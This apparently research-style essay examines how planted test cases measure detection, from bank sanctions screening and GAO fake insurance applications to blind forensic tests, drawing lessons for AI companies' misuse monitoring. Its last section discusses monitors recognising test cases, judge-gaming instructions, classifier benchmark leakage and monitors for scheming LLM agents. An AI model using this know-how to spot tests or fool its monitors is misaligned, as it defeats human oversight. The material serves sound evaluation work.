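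Performance improved as the testing went on. Firms may have repaired their systems, but they also had time to prepare, and KPMG's consultants advised them to run their own tests before the FCA's. The firms tested later may also have been better to begin with.

KPMG's consultants add that most low scores come from how a firm ran the test, and only some from a fault in the system. KPMG advises firms on these tests, so it has an interest in that explanation, but it could still be right. For instance, if staff load a test name into the wrong field, the system might miss it in the test but catch it in a real payment.

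Hong Kong's banking regulator ran a similar test in June 2017 that also looked at false alarms. *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (McGlynn, 2018), where "AIs" are authorised institutions such as banks, lists finding out whether staff could cope with the number of matches in their ordinary work as one aim. The FCA found some systems so sensitive that false alarms overstretched the staff, and others that missed a sanctioned person after a minor change to the name.

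Regulators in Gibraltar and the United Arab Emirates have since published similar findings. AML Analytics, which sells such tests, reports in *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* (2026) that Gibraltar's gambling regulator found the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on how firms had configured it. An AI company that buys a well-tested classifier would need to retest it with its own settings and traffic.

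When a firm loads a file of names into its screening software, it tests only the software. The FCA does not say whether firms used their live systems or copies. In either case the firm knew the names were a test, so the results are weak evidence of how its reviewers handle alerts on an ordinary day. This is a serious gap, because poor screening and poor handling of alerts were the two most common causes of the suspected breaches that firms reported. At one bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets bypassed the required escalation and missed a link between salary payments and a sanctioned shipowner.

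The tests can also miss payments that never reach the screening system. At another bank, a data feed between internal systems failed and left some transactions unscreened for a long time. Routine monitoring didn't reveal the failure, and the bank discovered it only in a later internal review. Loading a file of names into the screening software would not have revealed it either, but a test payment sent by the same route as the unscreened transactions probably would have.

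### Test transactions in live systems

New York's Part 504 rule comes closer to requiring such a test. It covers the systems that financial institutions use to monitor transactions for money laundering and to block payments that US sanctions prohibit. In the text published by Justia, institutions have to test both systems "end-to-end", before and after putting them into use. For the monitoring system, the testing includes, where relevant, the input data, how transactions are coded, the detection rules and the output. The institution must also identify every source of relevant data and make sure the data arrives complete.

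"End-to-end" has a narrower meaning here than in an end-to-end detection rate, because the items on the list run from the data source to the system's output. A separate item requires written procedures for investigating alerts and deciding what to do about them, but the rule doesn't explicitly require a test of how often investigators reach the right decision. It doesn't mention planted transactions either, so an institution could probably comply by replaying old transactions through a copy of its system.

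Money laundering is harder to plant than a sanctioned name because it often shows only in a pattern of payments across several accounts. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset with embedded laundering patterns, which firms will use to demonstrate new detection tools at an event. Trying several tools on the same data should make them easier to compare, but it won't show whether a bank's live system, with its own data feeds and investigators, would catch the same patterns.

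There is little public evidence that fraud teams run test transactions through live payment systems. The payments network Swift sells a service that resembles an ongoing testing programme, since it tests sanctions filters on a schedule and can repeat the same test to track changes. But the service doesn't cover fraud, and Swift advertises it as a way to test "without disrupting live operations".

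Fraud teams may well run live tests without disclosing them, since criminals could learn from the details. They also have reasons to avoid such tests, because a planted payment moves real money and detecting it could lead the bank to report an invented customer to the authorities. Letting a few suspect payments through as a control group does not replace live tests, because it covers only payments the system has already flagged.

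### Shell companies and the firms that sell them

A tester who poses as an ordinary customer can reach stages that a file of test data leaves out. Regulators call this mystery shopping. Focus Gaming News' *Maltese gambling regulator finds room for improvement in responsibility measures* describes an exercise covering 20 licensed gambling companies and 58 websites. People with gambling problems can exclude themselves from a site, but the regulator had heard that some could still play through other brands. The shoppers tested whether exclusion worked across brands, among other things, and most of the companies broadly met the regulator's expectations. An AI company could use the same method to check whether a user banned from one of its products can sign up for another.

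The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have used undercover customers on a much larger scale. They wrote to firms that set up companies for a fee and asked for shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business. Criminals can launder money or pay bribes through a shell company that nobody can trace to its owner, so international rules require these firms to collect identity documents. Their book *Global Shell Games* draws on more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

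*Global Shell Games* (2014), Sharman's post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, describes emails from 21 invented customers. Some of the customers' profiles contained red flags, signs of corruption or terrorism that should have prompted closer checks. In one part of the work, described in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked 1,264 firms for confidential incorporation. Their universities' ethics boards had approved the experiment, but the firms had not agreed to take part.

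*Anonymous shell companies* tests what makes a firm refuse to set up an anonymous company. Allred, Findley and colleagues emailed 1,639 firms in 176 countries to ask for one, and chose at random whether each email would also mention international law, the threat of penalties, norms of appropriate behaviour or, as a placebo, none of these. Random assignment should have made the groups alike on average in size, country and honesty, so any large difference between their replies would come from the wording. If firms refused more often after a reminder of the law, for example, ignorance of the rules would explain part of the problem.

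A substantial number of firms were willing to break the international standards. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less often than firms in developing countries. Many people would have predicted the opposite, since rich countries' governments have promoted these standards. A company that plants misuse cases only where it expects its detection to be weak could also guess wrong, and miss weaknesses elsewhere.

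The experiment sent each firm about two emails on average, too few to show much about any single firm, so it measures the industry or large groups within it. The team later repeated the company-formation experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results with a record of changes in countries' financial secrecy rules between 1990 and 2015. The comparison is useful because a government can tighten its rules without changing what firms do.

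### Why harmless enquiries matter

A firm that doesn't reply to an email is difficult to score. It may have noticed something suspicious, or it may ignore most emails from strangers. Harmless enquiries help to separate the two explanations. Suppose 65 of 100 firms ignore an email that hints at terrorism. A tester who sent nothing else might report a detection rate of 65%. But if 60 of 100 similar firms also ignore a harmless email, about 60 would have ignored anything, and the hint deterred only 5 of the other 40. In general,

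share deterred = (s − h) / (1 − h)

where s is the share of firms that turn away the suspicious approach and h is the share that turn away the harmless one. Here the answer is 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%.

The tester would have to send nearly 1,500 emails of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 60% and 65%. Experiments that compare each of several kinds of suspicious customer with a harmless one need thousands of emails.

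To find out whether a firm can tell a suspicious customer from an innocent one, the tester has to send both. The placebo emails to the company-formation firms don't count as innocent customers, because they still asked for an anonymous company, which the rules forbid. They serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of reminding firms of the law.

### The same experiment on banks

For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman incorporated a dozen real companies around the world and emailed internationally connected banks in the companies' names to ask for corporate accounts. They sent thousands of emails. Some of the companies posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, others showed signs of tax evasion, and the rest were innocuous. The amount of money the bank stood to gain also varied between emails.

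The rules require banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means examining risky customers more closely than safe ones. The team recorded whether a bank engaged with the enquiry, whether it offered its services and whether it properly identified the company's owners. On all of these measures, banks made little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk companies.

In signal detection terms, the banks' sensitivity (d′) was close to zero. A bank that demands proof of ownership from 70% of suspicious companies and 70% of innocuous ones has a d′ of zero, even though it appears to catch most of the suspicious ones. It would still do better than a bank that never asks, because some criminals would give up when asked for documents, but it would be choosing whom to question without regard to risk.

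Findley and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that banks weigh risk against reward, but then they should have responded to both, and they responded to neither. The second, known biases in how people judge risk, fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger differences than the team found. The third explanation, that banks follow routines and standard procedures whoever the customer is, fits better.

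*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, cites the study as evidence that banks "turn a blind eye" to risky customers, which suggests they see the risk and ignore it. The explanation based on routine is less damning, since staff working from a script may never consider the risk. It also calls for a different remedy, because higher fines would do little to change the behaviour of people who aren't weighing costs. Misuse reviewers who work from a checklist could likewise send the same warning to a fraudster and to a novelist researching fraud.

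The experiment is a limited measure of how easily criminals can open accounts. A reply or an offer of services comes early in the process, and a bank might still have refused the company later. Real criminals may also approach banks through a lawyer or an existing customer instead of sending unsolicited emails. These limits affect the estimate of how many suspicious customers would succeed more than the comparison with innocuous companies, which approached the banks in the same way.

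### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, follows its undercover cases much further. It applies for subsidised health insurance in the names of fictitious people. The federal Marketplace, a government website, checks applicants and pays the subsidy directly to their insurer.

In October 2024 the GAO submitted four applications with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. According to the GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), all four applicants got fully subsidised insurance for November and December, at a total cost of about $2,350 a month. The Marketplace's checks failed in different ways:

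| Route | Identity check | Further proof requested | Further proof sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Passed with fake documents | Income and citizenship | None |
| Website | Passed with fake documents | None | None |
| Broker listed on the website | No documents requested | Social Security number, income and citizenship | A fake citizenship document, which the Marketplace accepted |
| Broker found through an advertisement | No documents requested | Social Security number, income and citizenship | None, but the Marketplace said it had verified the income |

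Some of the automated checks worked, and a test of the software alone would have counted all four applicants as detected. Both website applicants failed the online identity check, which asks questions based on a person's credit history, but they got through by sending fake documents. The brokers' software flagged the other two applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified, but the brokers then phoned the Marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications.

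The Marketplace also gave applicants until after the end of 2024 to send most of their documents, by which time that year's insurance had already been paid for. An AI company that bans a fraudster after the fraud is finished has the same timing problem, even though it would record the ban as a successful detection.

The GAO then applied for 2025 insurance in the names of 20 fictitious people, including the original four. The Marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled one. The other 18 were still insured in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

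Neither failure clearly shows that anyone recognised a fake. In one, the broker stopped responding and the GAO gave up on the application. The broker may have been suspicious, or just busy. In the other, the Marketplace cancelled the insurance because the applicant had not sent proof of citizenship. It would presumably have done the same to a genuine applicant who had lost the papers. A harmless control would have been hard to arrange, since the GAO would have needed real people entitled to the subsidy.

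If the cancellation counts as a detection, the Marketplace caught 1 of the 19 applications that went ahead, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 25%. That interval applies only to applications like the GAO's. The GAO warns against generalising from its fictitious applicants to everyone who enrolls, so the result does not show that the Marketplace misses 95% of fraud. However, a single success with an invalid Social Security number is enough to show that the check can fail.

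The GAO also analysed enrolment records to find out whether real applications showed similar problems. It found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers with over a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2023 alone. One number had been used for more than 71 years of cover across over 125 policies. Some of these cases could be typing errors, but the Marketplace's checks should have caught many of the cases whatever the cause. The undercover applications show how an invalid number can get through, and the records suggest that numbers that should fail the checks often pass them.

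The results resemble those from earlier rounds of testing for 2014 to 2016. This suggests the weaknesses have lasted for about a decade, although a few separate rounds can't show whether the checks improved in between and then got worse again. The work was still under way when the GAO published a related report, *Health Insurance Marketplaces*, in July 2026.

### Buying fake engagement

Social networks are a closer comparison for AI companies, because they also use software to look for misuse across huge numbers of accounts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has tested these networks since 2019 by buying fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. The centre's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* reports that about four in five of the fake engagements from the first round were still online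 after four weeks.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. They published 126 non-political posts on seven networks from accounts they had created, and ordered fake engagement for the posts from commercial sellers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it, and checked what was left after four or five weeks.

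The method avoids much of the work of making a planted case realistic, because the team hired existing fake accounts with real histories instead of imitating them. Most of these accounts also promoted things like cryptocurrency scams. However, the sellers controlled the test. In a separate trial with advertisements, Instagram posts received more than three times as many fake comments as the team had ordered. The method also pays the people it is meant to expose.

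The 2025 results depend heavily on what counts as a detection:

| Network | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

The report gives two different figures for TikTok's engagement, one in the text and another in a table. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their paid likes and comments in place. Bluesky removed over half of the accounts but none of the paid engagement.

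On average, the networks removed 50% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. The average gives each network equal weight. Bluesky was new to the test, but leaving it out hardly changes the figure. The rise is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that each network got better at detecting misuse in general, because the team also used more sellers, and the new ones may have supplied cruder accounts.

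After five weeks the team reported a sample of fake accounts to the networks. None removed more than a quarter of them. X removed only 2.5% and VKontakte 2%, the lowest rates, even though these two had removed the most accounts on their own. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on their own detection systems than on reports from users. The accounts left to report on X and VKontakte may also have been the hardest to recognise, because the easier ones had already been removed. If so, the low rates partly reflect how good those networks' systems were. Similarly, an AI company's reviewers can seem to get worse after its monitor starts blocking the obvious cases automatically, because only the harder cases still reach them.

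The networks didn't know about the test until the team contacted them at the end. Only TikTok responded. When the team gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake engagement from those but left it on the others. An AI company should therefore check any repair to its monitor on new planted cases.

Fake engagement is also an example of a test without harmless controls, because the team didn't measure how many genuine likes and accounts the networks removed. X's better results could therefore come from a more accurate system or from a more aggressive one that also removed more real users. The evidence is better for a few of the team's own accounts. Bluesky removed all the accounts the team had used for posting, X removed two of four, and both gave inauthentic behaviour as the reason. This doesn't prove that the networks identified the fraud correctly, but it makes accidental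 removal less likely.

### Comparing the designs

| Test | Did those tested know? | Repeated? | Harmless controls? | What counts as a success for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK sanctions names | Yes | Yes, in a continuing programme | None reported | An alert |
| Shell companies | No | Yes | A placebo, but with the same forbidden request | A refusal or a demand for proper identification |
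| Bank accounts | No | No repeat reported | Yes | Closer checks on risky companies than on safe ones |
| Health insurance | No | Yes, in separate rounds | No | Refused or cancelled insurance |
| Fake engagement | Not until the end | Yes, six rounds | No | Removal of the account or the engagement |

Outsiders ran all the blind tests, and they could see only how the organisation finally responded. The GAO learned something about the stages before that response from the letters it received and from the brokers, but the researchers who emailed banks could not tell whether an unanswered message had reached a compliance officer or a spam filter. A company that plants its own cases can look at its logs, but it has more difficulty keeping the test secret from its own staff. An outside evaluator who ran the test and saw the logs only after a fixed date would have both secrecy and access to the logs.

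None of these undercover tests ran continuously, so they can show that detection changed between two rounds but not when. The improvement on social networks could have started a month after the 2024 test or a month before the next one. Without a date, the change is hard to link to a new classifier, a larger team or a new law.

Harmless controls would be fairly easy for an AI company to add. For the dating-app fraud described earlier, the control could be a companion app that tells its customers they are talking to an AI. Both sets of accounts would have similar instructions, histories and volumes of traffic, and the company would assign the apps to them at random. Suppose it suspends 30 of 100 fraudulent accounts and 20 of 100 harmless ones. By the formula for the share deterred, the company stopped (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 12.5%, of the frauds because it recognised something wrong.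 This assumes that whatever led it to suspend the harmless accounts, such as an unusual payment card or a sudden burst of messages, would have caught the same share of the frauds.

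## How people recognise planted cases

Once someone recognises a planted case, the test is no longer blind and the measured detection rate may be too high. Forensic laboratories, airports and online labour platforms have collected evidence on how often people recognise tests, what gives the tests away and how much recognition changes the results.

### Blind and open tests in laboratories

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples with known contents. Most of these tests are open. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that analysts are supposed to treat the samples like real evidence, but the packaging, paperwork and case numbers reveal that they are tests. They cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received some openly labelled samples and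 others disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more false-negative and false-positive errors on the disguised samples.

The false positives and false negatives together suggest that the laboratories were less able to tell positive samples from negative ones in their routine work, and didn't just have a higher threshold for reporting a positive result. They probably took less care when they didn't know they were being tested. An open test of misuse reviewers could therefore overstate their detection rate and understate their false alarm rate.

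A comparison like this needs harmless samples in both the open and blind conditions. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, included them in a pilot study of 50 commercial laboratories. They sent clean urine and urine with commonly abused drugs added, both openly and blind. But the laboratories had volunteered, so they may have been expecting disguised samples, which could make the blind results look better than everyday work.

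### Houston's mock cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has run a blind testing programme since September 2015. By 2018 it was aiming for mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly output, or about 30 drug cases and 14 toxicology cases a month. A quality division separate from the sections being tested runs the programme.

To make a drink-driving case, for example, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label and puts the tubes in the kit that the police normally use. Staff fill in the form with an invented name and driving licence number. The police records system generates the case number near the date of the supposed offence. Other kinds of evidence go through the police property room, and the request for analysis appears under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The division then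 tells the officer about the test, in case an analyst asks a question.

By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 cases in the programme, and analysts had recognised 51. But 40 of the 901 were second opinions on firearms, in which the examiners knew they were taking part in a blind check. Without those, analysts recognised 51 of 861, or 6%:

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
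| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital and audio/video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Some mock cases were too tidy. Analysts noticed neat handwriting on forms that police officers usually scrawl, fired bullets that looked "too clean", and fingerprints that were "too good". One crowbar had prints where nobody would normally hold it. The quality division responded by writing more messily, sometimes with their non-dominant hand, and by using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy.

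People recognised other planted cases by the links between them. Several toxicology kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together and ended up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. Records also provided clues, as when an examiner saw that the quality division had handled an item.

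People could recognise planted misuse from similar clues. A fictional fraudster's messages might be unusually clear because an AI wrote them, ten test accounts might date from the same afternoon, or an account's history might show that a colleague on the test team had opened it.

The 6% covers only the cases that analysts reported. The laboratory encourages reporting by giving a coffee-shop gift card for each correct identification and charging $1 for each wrong one. If the card is worth $5, an analyst gains on average by naming any case that has more than a one-in-six chance of being a test. Naming cases at random would lose money, because only about one case in 20 is a test.

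Some of the 51 may still have been lucky guesses. One firearms examiner correctly identified a mock case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Hundl and colleagues don't report how many real cases analysts mistook for mock ones, so readers can't calculate how well the analysts told the two apart.

### What counted as a success in Houston

The laboratory judged all 901 cases satisfactory. But in one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and went ahead with a drug analysis that made that examination impossible. The laboratory scored drug cases on whether the analyst reported the expected substance, so the mistake didn't affect the result, but it led the laboratory to add another check.

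*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases completed by June 2021. Examiners never matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun or ruled out the right one. But they called 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer inconclusive. The share was 31% when the items came from the same gun and 74% when they came from different guns. The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive result as an error, and it deliberately chose difficult items.

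An AI company would have to make a similar choice about alerts that a reviewer leaves undecided. If reviewers uphold 50 of 100 planted cases, dismiss 10 and leave 40 undecided, the detection rate is 50% of all 100 cases. Leaving out the undecided cases would raise it to 83%, though none of those 40 led to any action.

### Flaws in projected X-ray images

Threat image projection can give itself away when the software puts a weapon somewhere implausible. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats from one European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. Later descriptions of the results differ over whether one image in six or one in three looked artificial. Both figures come from the survey, but they measure different things:

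| What the screeners reported | Share of images |
|---|---|
| The threat seemed to pass through another object, or was in an unlikely place | 17% |
| The threat lay at an odd angle to the things around it | 15% |
| Either of these flaws | 24% |
| The scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse | 26% |
| Either flaw or an unrealistic scenario | 34% |
| The threat looked artificial in general | 14% |

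Each flaw, counted separately, affected about one in six images. About one in four images had a visible flaw, and about one in three were unrealistic for one reason or another.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested whether the flaws made threats easier to find. They used the same 600 images with 83 other screeners from a large European airport. Each screener inspected 600 images, of which 150 contained a projected threat, and marked the position of anything suspicious. The team estimated the effect of each flaw while accounting for how hard the weapon was to recognise, how much other items covered it and how cluttered the bag was.

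Poor alignment reduced the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the overall miss rate by 6.5 / 6, or 1.1 points. At the airport that supplied the images, the rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. If the team's model of how the flaws affect detection is correct, the margin of error in their estimate puts the new rate between about 12.3% and 13.3%.

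Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. The team suggests that screeners notice an odd angle before they have identified the object, but have to find a weapon before they can notice that it runs through the heel of a shoe. If so, a flaw can help someone catch a planted case without making them suspect a test, and asking people which cases they recognised as planted would not reveal this effect.

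At this airport, these flaws explain little of the gap between projected threats and real ones. Simple bags seem to matter much more, since the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the team left out images of uncluttered bags and trays. An AI company could likewise remove the signs that its planted conversations are synthetic and still overestimate its detection rate because the fraud in them is too obvious.

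Airports could avoid many of the flaws by projecting threats mainly into bags. In the 2022 survey, 7% of threats in bags had a visible flaw, compared with 45% of threats among loose items in a tray. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise airports to keep some threats in trays, because screeners might otherwise pay less attention to trays.

### Shared knowledge of hidden questions

People can also recognise even a realistic case because they have seen it before or heard about it from a colleague. This is a known problem in crowdsourcing, where companies pay large numbers of people online to do small tasks such as labelling text. To check the work, companies mix in questions whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a better way to choose such questions for people who label data for language models, but notes that workers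 can defeat the method by cooperating with each other.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool what they have seen can pick out test questions by how often they appear, even if the wording doesn't distinguish them. Test questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse them. In one example, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 test questions, three workers answer each ordinary question, and every worker starts with ten test questions. After 100 workers have joined, each test question has appeared at least ten times on average, while no ordinary question has appeared more than three times.

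The team simulated this using records from two real jobs. They assumed every worker shared information and answered only the questions that looked like tests. In the first job, workers could finish in as little as a fifth of the original time, and their average accuracy on the test questions stayed above the 70% needed to keep working. In the second, workers saved about half the time. The time saving would be negligible if only 10% of workers took part.

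Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people, some had a tool that marked every test question. They spent longer on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the others didn't fall. It was 89%, compared with 66% in a control group without the tool. The tool probably helped less than this difference suggests, because the control group may have done unusually badly. Workers in an earlier trial had averaged about 90% on the ordinary questions without any tool. The workers also knew they were in an experiment, which may have discouraged them from skipping questions.

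Misuse reviewers often work in the same team and discuss odd cases, so they can share what they know without special software. If a company plants five cases a week from a library of 50, each case returns about every ten weeks. Reviewers might recognise the same invented victim the third time, especially if real frauds rarely repeat details so exactly.

### A warning to airport staff

In April 2006 the US Transportation Security Administration accidentally exposed covert tests of its own checkpoints. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), this began when a security director in Minneapolis sent an email titled "TEST WARNING" to NetHub, the office that passed operational messages to airports. The email contained notices that airport directors had sent each other about tests of security procedures. The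 NetHub manager who received it thought people outside the government might be testing airports without permission.

NetHub then warned staff about a secret test at Jacksonville airport in Florida, describing how the testers worked and what they looked like, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The warning attributed the test to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Transportation Department, although the inspector general was the one running covert tests at the time.

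Hawley (2007), then the TSA's head, told a congressional committee that the sender had known nothing about the covert tests and had not meant to tip anyone off. A senior official had the message recalled after 13 minutes, but that didn't help with anyone who had already read it. The inspector general still concluded that TSA officials had compromised the tests and had not tried to report it. Both accounts could be true, since a warning spoils a test whether or not it is deliberate.

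If Hawley's account is right, the secrecy contributed to the leak. People who didn't know about the tests noticed something strange and warned their colleagues, which is what they should do about a real threat. A misuse reviewer might likewise ask in the team chat whether anyone else has seen a suspicious group of companion apps. Forbidding such questions would make the team worse at catching real fraud.

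The company could instead make sure someone who knows about the planted cases sees these messages. That person would record when the discussion started but wouldn't stop it. The company could then score the case as one detection by the team, and leave out related cases that reviewers caught only after the warning.

### Lazear's model of secret and announced tests

Whether people know what a test will cover also affects how hard they work. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to speed enforcement. Police can't watch the whole road, so they must decide whether to reveal where they are.

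Suppose a road is ten miles long and the police can watch two of those miles. Keeping to the speed limit costs a driver $1 a mile in lost time, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is $8. If the police hide, the expected fine for speeding is 2/10 × $8, or $1.60 a mile, which is more than $1, so the driver obeys the limit on all ten miles. If the police announce where they are, the driver obeys it only on the two watched miles.

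With a $4 fine, the result is reversed. The expected fine from hidden police is only 80 cents a mile, so the driver speeds everywhere. Announcing the two watched miles at least makes the driver slow down there. In general, if the police watch k of N miles, the fine is F and obeying costs c per mile, the driver obeys on

- all N miles if the police hide and kF/N > c, and otherwise none
- k miles if the police announce their positions and F > c, and otherwise none.

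Secret tests produce more effort when the work is easy or failure has serious consequences. Announced tests work better when the work is so hard that a small chance of being tested wouldn't motivate anyone. Lazear concludes that students who find learning difficult should know exactly what an exam requires.

Suppose reviewers have to check for ten types of misuse. A team with enough time might check all ten carefully if any of them could be in the test. An overloaded team might do better if managers announced that they would test only the two most dangerous types. But the detection rate on those two would then show little about the other eight.

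A third option is to concentrate the tests in time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of heavy policing can be the best use of limited resources, and they find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. In the example with the $4 fine, the police could watch four miles on half of the days and none on the others. If drivers know which days are crackdown days but not where the police are, the expected fine on those days is $1.60 a mile and drivers obey on the whole road. They therefore obey on an average of five miles a day, compared with two if the police announced their positions every day.

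A company could run crackdowns using planted cases in the same way, but the results would overstate how well its reviewers work in other months. The model also assumes that people weigh the chance of a penalty. The undercover experiment on banks suggested that staff often follow a routine instead. If so, neither secret nor announced tests would change their effort much.

If reviewers can recognise individual planted cases, they know when they are being tested, as they would in an announced test. At worst, they review only the planted cases carefully, like the workers in the crowdsourcing simulation.

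Open tests can still be useful for training. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compares several common ways to improve the work of people who draw boxes around objects in images. The only one that helped was including openly marked test questions and regularly telling workers how accurate they were. A company could use open cases to teach its reviewers and separate blind cases to measure their detection rate.

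### Making recognition rarer and measuring it

Planted cases should reach reviewers through the same channels as real ones. For an AI company, this means opening test accounts through the public sign-up page, spreading them over weeks and giving variants of the same script to reviewers who don't work together. Someone outside the test team should also look at everything a reviewer can see, including account histories and access logs.

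In Houston, case managers handle communication between the people who request tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls this arrangement necessary for blind testing. Analysts who never deal directly with police officers have fewer chances to discover that a case is fake. At an AI company, a separate support team could handle messages to suspected users, so reviewers wouldn't see any strange replies from a test account.

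Few people should know which cases are planted, though it is hard to limit this knowledge to those who hold the register. Houston's case management software has had the ability since 2017 to hide which cases are mock from everyone outside the quality division. But managers in some sections still prepare or assign the mock cases because they have the expertise. An AI company could ask former reviewers to write its cases, since they know what real misuse looks like and no longer judge alerts.

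A company should retire a planted case as soon as a reviewer recognises it, along with any others that share the same giveaway. It can often reuse the underlying fraud with new characters, wording and accounts. Rotating a small library of cases is less effective. In a simulation by Checco and colleagues, always choosing the test question that workers had seen least often made almost no difference.

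Asking reviewers to name suspected tests shows which cases to replace, but Houston's rewards also made analysts unusually aware of the programme. A less conspicuous method is to take a random selection of closed alerts, both real and planted, and ask the reviewer who closed each one how likely they think it was a test. If reviewers suspect 10% of the planted cases and 10% of the real ones, they can't tell the difference. If they suspect almost none of the real ones, some details are giving the tests away.

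The answers can also be used to work out the most that recognition could have raised the detection rate. Suppose 100 planted cases reach the reviewers, who uphold 80 and say afterwards that they recognised 10 of those as tests. Without recognition, their detection rate would have been between 70%, if they had dismissed all 10, and 80%, if they had still upheld them all.

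## How automated monitors come to recognise planted cases

An automated monitor can also come to treat planted cases differently from real misuse. It may have been trained on them, or it may respond to features that only planted cases have. If the monitor is a language model, it may infer that a conversation is a test. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, writing new cases helps if the monitor has memorised the old ones, but not if it is responding to features that the new cases share.

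### Leakage into training

If planted cases get into the monitor's training data labelled "misuse", they inflate later detection rates. Suppose a company has 200 planted cases and its monitor catches 60% of them. Half of the cases then leak into the training data. If the retrained monitor catches 95% of the leaked cases and still 60% of the rest, the measured detection rate rises to 77.5%, although the monitor is no better at catching cases it hasn't seen.

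Planted cases can leak into a monitor without retraining if staff adjust its written instructions until it does well on those cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which new instructions that copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of outputs that passed the judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision in doing so did not change.

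Public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data of some commercial and open safety models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that classify requests as safe or harmful. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. For one of IBM's models, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data, but the study doesn't show this. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business, so they may simply have been harder.

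Training on synthetic cases can still produce a good monitor. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tuned monitors on two sets of 1,000 synthetic agent transcripts. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in functioning software environments. Half of these transcripts contained a harmful task that the researchers had secretly assigned. They measured the average detection rate as the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20%, so a monitor that guessed at random would score 10%. The best monitors from simple tuning scored 85% and 87%. A monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments scored 81%, so using synthetic data does not seem to have reduced detection.

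More intensive tuning mostly didn't raise the score further and sometimes lowered it, apparently because it fitted the monitors to quirks of the synthetic transcripts. The test cases were also artificial, so the study can't show how well the monitors would detect an agent that schemed of its own accord.

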